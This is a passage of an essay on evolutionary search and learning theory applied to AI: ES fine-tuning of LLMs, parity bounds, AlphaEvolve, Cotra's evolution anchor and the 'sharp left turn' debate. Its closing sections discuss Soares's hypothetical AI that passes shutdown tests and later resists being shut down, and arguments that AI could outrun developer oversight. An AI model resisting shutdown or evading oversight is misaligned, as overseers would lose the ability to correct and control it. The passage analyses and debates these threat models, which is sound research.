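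Suppose the original model scores 60 percent and two perturbed copies score 52 and 48. Both are worse, but ES compares them with their average of 50, so it moves towards the first and away from the second. In a space with billions of dimensions, all random perturbations have almost exactly the same length, so a general downward curvature lowers all their scores by about the same amount and doesn't affect the comparison. The update is also much shorter than the perturbations, about one-eleventh as long with the settings of Dailey and colleagues. The drop in score from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is less than 1 percent as large for the updated model as for a typical perturbed copy.

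Some smaller perturbations did beat the original, but they produced slower learning because irregularities in the reward obscured the differences between them. Moving towards only the best of the 30 also worked less well than averaging. The gain per step levelled off at a population of about 30, once the sideways movement did little harm.

This fits the calculation with r curved directions. Qiu and colleagues had suggested a link to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which found that adjusting a few combinations of parameters can fine-tune a pretrained model as effectively as adjusting every parameter. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct ES "ineffective and unstable" for large models because random perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the best direction. The geometric claim is correct, but it makes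 ES ineffective only if moving in the other directions harms performance.

After 500 iterations with these settings, random drift moves each weight by about 0.002, twice the size of a test perturbation. Useful movement accumulates faster, but even if the best direction never changed, the drift would still be about 680 times as long as the useful movement. Drift that is harmless for one task may still damage other abilities, which may be why ES can make models forget.

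The form of the reward matters too. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ES can work with a single pair of opposite perturbations if the reward is finely graded. With right-or-wrong rewards, most pairs tie and provide no signal. The paper also attributes failures in small populations to the rescaling of scores. With two copies, the rescaled scores are always 1 and −1, whether the original difference was large or trivial.

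### Parity and intermediate steps

The parity bound applies to ES because it learns about the target only through scores. Ordinary gradient descent with large batches has the same difficulty. For a parity of 50 conditions, the part of each gradient entry that depends on the target is typically at most 2^(−25) in size, or about 3 × 10^(−8), if the output changes with each weight at a rate of at most 1. Sampling noise in a batch of b examples is around 1/√b, so the batch would need about 10^15 examples before the signal stood out. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) describes results of this kind as showing that gradient descent gets stuck at a suboptimal point. Gaussian elimination avoids the problem by combining examples. As *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (2017) notes, ordinary statistical queries cannot do this because each one evaluates a single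 example at a time.

Parities of a few conditions are learnable. With 50 conditions, there are 19,600 possible subsets of three, but about 10 billion subsets of ten. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that gradient descent using only the sign of each gradient entry can match the lower bound for statistical queries. The bound in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) implies that finding 25 relevant conditions among 100 requires at least 31 million queries, or a tolerance finer than one in 31 million, if the inputs contain no information about which conditions matter.

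Labels for intermediate steps remove the difficulty. Suppose the target is the parity of 25 conditions out of 50, and each example also states the parity of the first two relevant conditions, then of the first three, and so on. The learner can find the first intermediate parity by testing all 1,225 pairs of conditions. It then treats that parity as a new input and looks for the pair that gives the next intermediate parity. The parity of the correct pair has a correlation of 1 with the label, and the parity of every other pair has a correlation of 0, so correlational queries are enough. The 24 steps involve about 45,000 pairs, compared with 10^15 possible parities. Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any statistical-query algorithm, so it can learn the parity this way too.

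Valiant's evolvable target pursuit uses the same solution, with fitness benefits in place of labels. In both cases, the sequence of intermediate targets contains information about the hidden subset. A teacher who writes out the steps must know which conditions are relevant, and evolution has no such teacher.

### Programs mutated by a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a population of computer programs, uses language models to propose changes to them, and scores the results with automatic tests. These changes are far from random, but Valiant's model requires only that the mutation procedure be efficient, and a fixed language model with a limited amount of computation meets that requirement.

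Whether the parity bound applies depends on the information in the prompt. Suppose a program has to compute a hidden parity of 50 conditions under uniform inputs, and the language model is given only each program's accuracy. The bound then applies however capable the model is. If the prompt also lists the inputs on which a program failed, each failure reveals a correct label, and the model can find the parity by Gaussian elimination.

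In Valiant's model, experiences affect the next genome only through total performance. AlphaEvolve can break this rule because its prompts can include the results of running earlier programs as well as their scores. When the language model reads individual failures, a program's experiences directly shape its offspring, much as in Lamarckian inheritance. If the language model can read the test's code, the target may not be hidden at all.

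Evolvability requires one mutation procedure to work for a whole class of targets, but a language model's training data may contain the answer to a particular problem, or something close to it. The model's success on one problem is therefore weak evidence about what this kind of search can learn in general. A fairer test would draw many hidden targets at random from a class and vary whether the model is given scores alone or individual failures.

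### Gradient descent as cumulative selection

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent is a form of cumulative selection, which he defines by three conditions. The features of a system must vary at random, some states must persist longer than others, and a state's persistence must be similar to that of recent states. In a neural network, the features are the weights. Random batches make the weights vary, large gradients make poor weights change faster than good ones, and a low learning rate keeps successive states similar.

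Random variation is the hardest requirement to meet, because the gradient determines most of the change. Arthur concedes this and compares training to selective breeding, but a breeder chooses among variants that have already arisen, while a gradient specifies which variant to produce. Gradient descent on the full dataset has no randomness after the start, so it would not count as cumulative selection, even though it may follow almost the same path as training on large random batches.

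A network can also persist without performing well. At the start of training on a 50-condition parity, a network has almost no useful gradient, so with very large batches it could stay nearly unchanged for a long time while guessing at random. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state more persistent, so this useless network could count as well adapted. Small batches reduce the problem because their noise keeps changing a poor network, whereas a network that fits every example exactly has no gradient on any batch, so it stays the same.

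The version of ES used by Qiu and colleagues rescales the scores in every iteration, so the length of each update depends almost entirely on the learning rate, the population size and the number of parameters. Good weights therefore change as fast as bad ones. If the weights are the features, this version fails the persistence condition, which gradient descent meets. One could choose accuracy as the feature instead, but then the classification depends on how the investigator describes the system.

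The definition excludes random search, which has no memory, neutral drift, which has no differences in persistence, and a sieve that sorts gravel, which produces no new variation. But it includes both a method that gets one score per evaluation and one that gets billions of numbers, and it would not distinguish a learner that can find parities from one that cannot. Arthur includes neural networks "mostly to stimulate ideas" and leaves them out of his table of examples. The type of feedback a process gets is a much better predictor of what it can learn, and how many evaluations it will take, than whether it counts as cumulative selection.

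## Arguments from evolution about artificial intelligence

Some writers use evolution to draw conclusions about AI. They argue that the first stage of a model's training corresponds to the evolution of a species, that evolution's total computation indicates how much computation human-level AI would need, or that AI systems may suddenly outgrow their training as humans outgrew natural selection. Theorems about selection bear on only some of these arguments' premises.

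### Pre-training as "crappy evolution"

Language models start with pre-training, in which gradient descent adjusts a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Training on particular tasks comes later. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pre-training "crappy evolution" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

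1. Evolution equips animals with abilities before they learn anything. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth.
2. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but imitating text from the internet also gives a model built-in knowledge and intelligence.
3. Later training on a task therefore corresponds to what an animal learns during its life.

If pre-training stands in for evolution, a fair comparison between how fast a model and a person learn begins only after pre-training ends. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Someone who read four words a second for 20 years, without sleeping, would read 2.5 billion words, over 4,000 times less. If pre-training were instead the equivalent of a child's education, a model that needed so much text would be a terrible learner.

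Patel replied that everything evolution passes on must fit in about 3 gigabytes of DNA, though the actual limit is 0.75 gigabytes. The genome is too small to list the brain's synapses, so he thinks evolution mainly found an algorithm for learning during life, whereas pre-training supplies the knowledge itself. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, nearly 190 times the genome's capacity.

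Karpathy accepted much of this. In his view, pre-training stores facts and, separately, builds internal procedures such as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input text without changing its weights. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees with Patel for a different reason. He thinks evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, using remarkably few bits. The inborn burrowing of deer mice is a good example.

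### Data for a new task

Mowshowitz considers sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example, the more important difference between models and people. Learning theory suggests why it is hard to separate knowledge from a learning algorithm here. For a learner that picks any rule consistent with its examples, the PAC bound on the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. With 10^30 candidates, about 1,430 examples are enough for at most 5 percent error with 90 percent confidence. If earlier training has narrowed the candidates to 1,000, about 185 are enough. The bound is the same whether stored knowledge or a better learning algorithm narrowed the candidates. But if the narrowing excluded the right rule and all close approximations to it, no number of examples will give the learner a low error rate.

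The two views therefore differ mainly in what they predict for unfamiliar tasks. If pre-training mostly supplies knowledge, a model should need few examples for tasks that resemble its training text and many more for tasks that resemble it less. If pre-training supplies a general way of learning, the number of examples should rise much less on unfamiliar tasks. Karpathy's own observation that AI agents struggle with things unlike the internet fits the first prediction better.

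Experiments from 2026, such as Gan and Isola's random search around pretrained models, show that pre-training makes many tasks easy to learn. However, these experiments have relied heavily on tasks that are common on the internet, such as arithmetic puzzles and school mathematics, so both views predict the result. A better test would use invented rules that differ from the training text to varying degrees, and count how many examples models and people need to learn each rule.

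Patel's 35-million-fold difference between the two kinds of learning measures storage space rather than information. Llama 3's weights can store only about 0.07 bits per token of pre-training text, while the working memory it builds up in a conversation grows by 320 kilobytes per token. But the working memory cannot contain more information about the text than the text does, and one token carries at most 17 bits because Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The difference in information is therefore at most a factor of about 240.

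The formal results are consistent with inborn abilities, since selection can evolve useful functions. They contradict any claim that pre-training works the same way as evolution, because gradient descent uses much richer feedback than selection.

Pre-training is in another respect more like evolution than Patel's contrast suggests, because it rewards the ability to learn as well as knowledge, much as selection does in the Baldwin effect. A model predicts the thousandth token of a document better if it has learned something from the first 999, and it loses its working memory when the document ends. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the neuroscientist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) points out that the two rewards compete, because a model that already knows a textbook gains nothing by learning from it. The small genome limits this problem in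 evolution, but pre-training has no comparable limit. None of the theorems establish how far a pretrained model's abilities extend to unfamiliar tasks, which remains an empirical question.

### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft forecast of when AI might become transformative, meaning that its effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. As the research group Epoch AI summarises the report, Cotra based the estimate on several "biological anchors":

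| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A network as powerful as the brain | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
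| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all of these were much too low. Cotra's central forecast for transformative AI was about 2050.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that gives 10^41 FLOP. The argument depends on the assumption that human engineers' methods will be at least as efficient as natural selection. If so, 10^41 FLOP should be enough to produce human-level intelligence, because natural selection produced it with that much.

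As of 2026, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large, and training runs will need about 20 more years to reach it even if they keep growing fivefold each year. Developers also have not made every new model larger. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5, but OpenAI broke with that trend.

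Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but their budgets limit how large those runs could be. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year. At roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar, spending a whole year's budget on one model would buy 4 × 10^28 FLOP. Better algorithms also achieve the same results with fewer operations, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, puts this improvement at threefold a year. After six years of such progress, this hypothetical run would be equivalent to 3 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is still only about one three-billionth of the anchor.

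Yet the evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models can complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If systems like these are close to being transformative, the evolution anchor greatly overestimates the computation required. It was only a small part of Cotra's forecast, though. Astral Codex Ten blames the forecast's late date mainly on algorithmic progress, which Cotra had expected to be about 30 percent a year. (The same article gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure.)

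### Upper bounds and feedback

An overestimate could still be a valid upper bound, and the formal results offer some support for this. A learner can simulate any evolutionary process in Valiant's model, so given the same mutation procedure and the same experiences, it would need no more evaluations than evolution did.

AI developers, however, do not know the mutation procedure in enough detail to copy it, and they would have to supply the experiences. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that 10^41 FLOP is not a true upper bound because it covers only the animals' brains, and a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate an environment. Simulating a worm's body and the soil around it could easily take more computation than the 10^4 FLOP per second for its nervous system. Sempere thinks the error could be many orders of magnitude.

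Another problem is that human evolution may have depended on luck. Valiant's definition requires selection to succeed reliably, whereas the evolution anchor is based on one success on one planet. If most planets with worms never produce anything like humans, the expected computation needed to repeat the process could be far more than 10^41 floating-point operations.

The anchor is probably too high because selection works with poor feedback. The nervous system of a worm that lives for ten days performs about 10^10 operations, which affect selection only through the number of offspring the worm leaves. The human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, so 10^41 FLOP is about 2 × 10^31 operations per bit. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 took about 6 × 10^12 operations per bit of its weights. Many of the bits in those weights may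 be useless, as may much of the genome, but it would take a great deal of waste to close a gap of 18 orders of magnitude.

Evolution's experiences also don't convert into training examples at a fixed rate. For conjunctions, much of the gap between evolution and a PAC learner was due to the particular evolutionary process, whereas for large parity functions no mutation procedure can close the gap. A lower bound proved for selection therefore does not apply to a learner with richer feedback, and the advantage of that feedback depends on the function being learned. Nobody knows which class of functions would represent human intelligence. The theorems are thus evidence against using the resources evolution needed to estimate what other kinds of learner need, but they don't establish whether 10^41 is the right count of evolution's operations.

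### The sharp left turn

The most alarming argument from evolution concerns control. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while the training that made it safe stops working. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this happened to humans:

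1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for reproductive success, but at some point human abilities shot ahead of anything that selection had rewarded. Nobody had to breed generations of rocket engineers before the Moon landing.
2. Human aims did not develop in the same way. People now understand reproductive success well enough to pursue it deliberately, but they use contraception and eat for pleasure.
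3. The reason is general. Accurate reasoning has a common structure that many different situations teach, whereas nothing comparable pulls a system's aims towards those its designers wanted.
4. AI training resembles natural selection closely enough for the same thing to happen again.

Soares imagines a company that trains its AI to let operators remove it from computer games. The AI passes every test, but after it becomes generally capable, it understands that being shut down would interfere with its goals and begins to resist.

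The alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with evolution in a 2023 essay. Pope argued that in most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only small changes in gene frequencies carry over. A brain that updates itself twice a second loses over a billion updates after 20 years of life. Human progress became vastly faster once people could pass on a small part of what they had learned through culture. AI training already keeps what it learns in the weights, so it has no similar loss to eliminate. To reproduce the human jump, developers would have to give an inner learning process billions of times as much optimisation as the outer one, then delete the results after every outer step.

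### Replies to Pope

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their reproductive success, everyone would find this reassuring about AI. The actual history should therefore count as evidence for concern. This is a fair objection to Pope's strongest claim, that evolution provides no evidence at all. But how much the evidence should count still depends on whether Pope has identified the real cause of the jump in human abilities. If he has, and AI development lacks that cause, human history provides very little evidence for concern.

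The explanation is probably incomplete. Many animals pass on some learned behaviour by imitation or teaching, so this kind of transmission existed before humans did. Something else must have made it much more valuable to our ancestors. If that was, for example, language or a body of ideas that could itself evolve, AI development may have an equivalent.

Mowshowitz also proposes AI systems that do AI research as an equivalent. They would resemble people who find better ways to teach other people, but could work faster and in many copies. Pope had accepted that this could speed up progress, but expected a less abrupt change that would leave time for experiments. The dispute was over whether experiments on weaker systems would reveal how stronger ones behave, which Mowshowitz doubts.

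*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) describes three ingredients of human progress: people generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and build on those indefinitely. Byrnes thinks Pope explained only one of the three. Language models already share ideas well. But mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which of their ideas make sense and can permanently change what they believe. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that public models did not do this to any significant degree, partly because what a model works out in a conversation does not change its weights. He expected that later systems would do it, and that they could then move far beyond the situations in which developers had tested them.

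### Byrnes's case against the analogy

Although Byrnes defends part of Soares's conclusion, he thinks evolution is a poor model for AI development. His 2021 essay defines the analogy by three features: an outer search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search. He expected AI developers to write the learning algorithm themselves, as engineers designed aircraft without an evolutionary search. On this view, the programmers take the place of evolution, the genome corresponds to the program code, learning during life corresponds to training, and the adult corresponds to the trained model.

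One of Byrnes's reasons resembles the point about limited information per generation. If each candidate learner has to train for months before anyone can tell how good it is, an outer search would receive perhaps dozens of bits during a whole project. That is enough to adjust a few settings but not to invent a learning algorithm.

This reasoning applies less well to a search that doesn't start each candidate from scratch and produces a system that both knows things and can learn more. Byrnes thought such a search unlikely but called this probably the weakest link in that part of his argument, and pre-training has since made it more plausible. Gradient descent produced in-context learning, a learning procedure that no programmer wrote. Karpathy described experiments in which a network reads pairs of numbers that lie on a line and predicts the next one, apparently using internal steps similar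 to gradient descent. These abilities show that an outer search can produce an inner learner, though they fall short of the open-ended learning Byrnes had in mind.

In 2025 Byrnes replaced evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who wants humans to have as many descendants as possible. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tests the design in Africa 100,000 years ago. The design works there, but when she returns in 2025 she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives and weight-loss drugs. The people she designed have changed their surroundings, and their drives have led to behaviour she did not foresee. This failure does not come from a wasteful outer search, so Pope's explanation of the human jump does not remove the worry.

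Evolution also left humans unsupervised for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch their systems, test them and intervene. Byrnes concedes that this makes a big difference, but doubts that people could keep up with an AI that constantly makes its own discoveries. Pope and others argue that aims may carry over to new situations better than abilities do, since it is often easier to know what one wants than how to achieve it. Someone who has no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still firmly oppose making one. The disagreement is then about whether training produces a motive that strong.

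### Learners that outrun their training

The formal results support one premise of Soares's argument, that an inner learner can do things the outer process cannot. For example, an organism can learn a parity function of many variables during its life.

The theorems also support Pope's claim that evolution and AI training differ in the feedback they receive and in what they keep. But a trained model might still be able to learn things that its training process could not. Gradient descent with large batches cannot efficiently learn a large parity either, but a model that could read enough labelled examples in its context and solve the resulting equations would find the parity immediately, without changing its weights. The theorems do not show whether ordinary training would produce such a model, or whether the ability would appear suddenly.

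The claim that abilities extend further than aims lies outside Valiant's model, which has a single measure of performance and does not separate what an organism can do from what it is trying to do. If sweet foods are always nourishing, an animal that seeks sweetness performs as well as one that seeks nourishment, so selection does not favor either. Soares's examples of misdirected aims could arise this way. But selection also does not favor either of two ways of reasoning that agree in every past situation, and when the environment changes, the PAC guarantee no longer holds for abilities or aims. Soares's argument needs the further premise that feedback from the world continues to correct bad reasoning after training ends but does not correct bad aims. That premise may well be true, but learning theory has not proved it.
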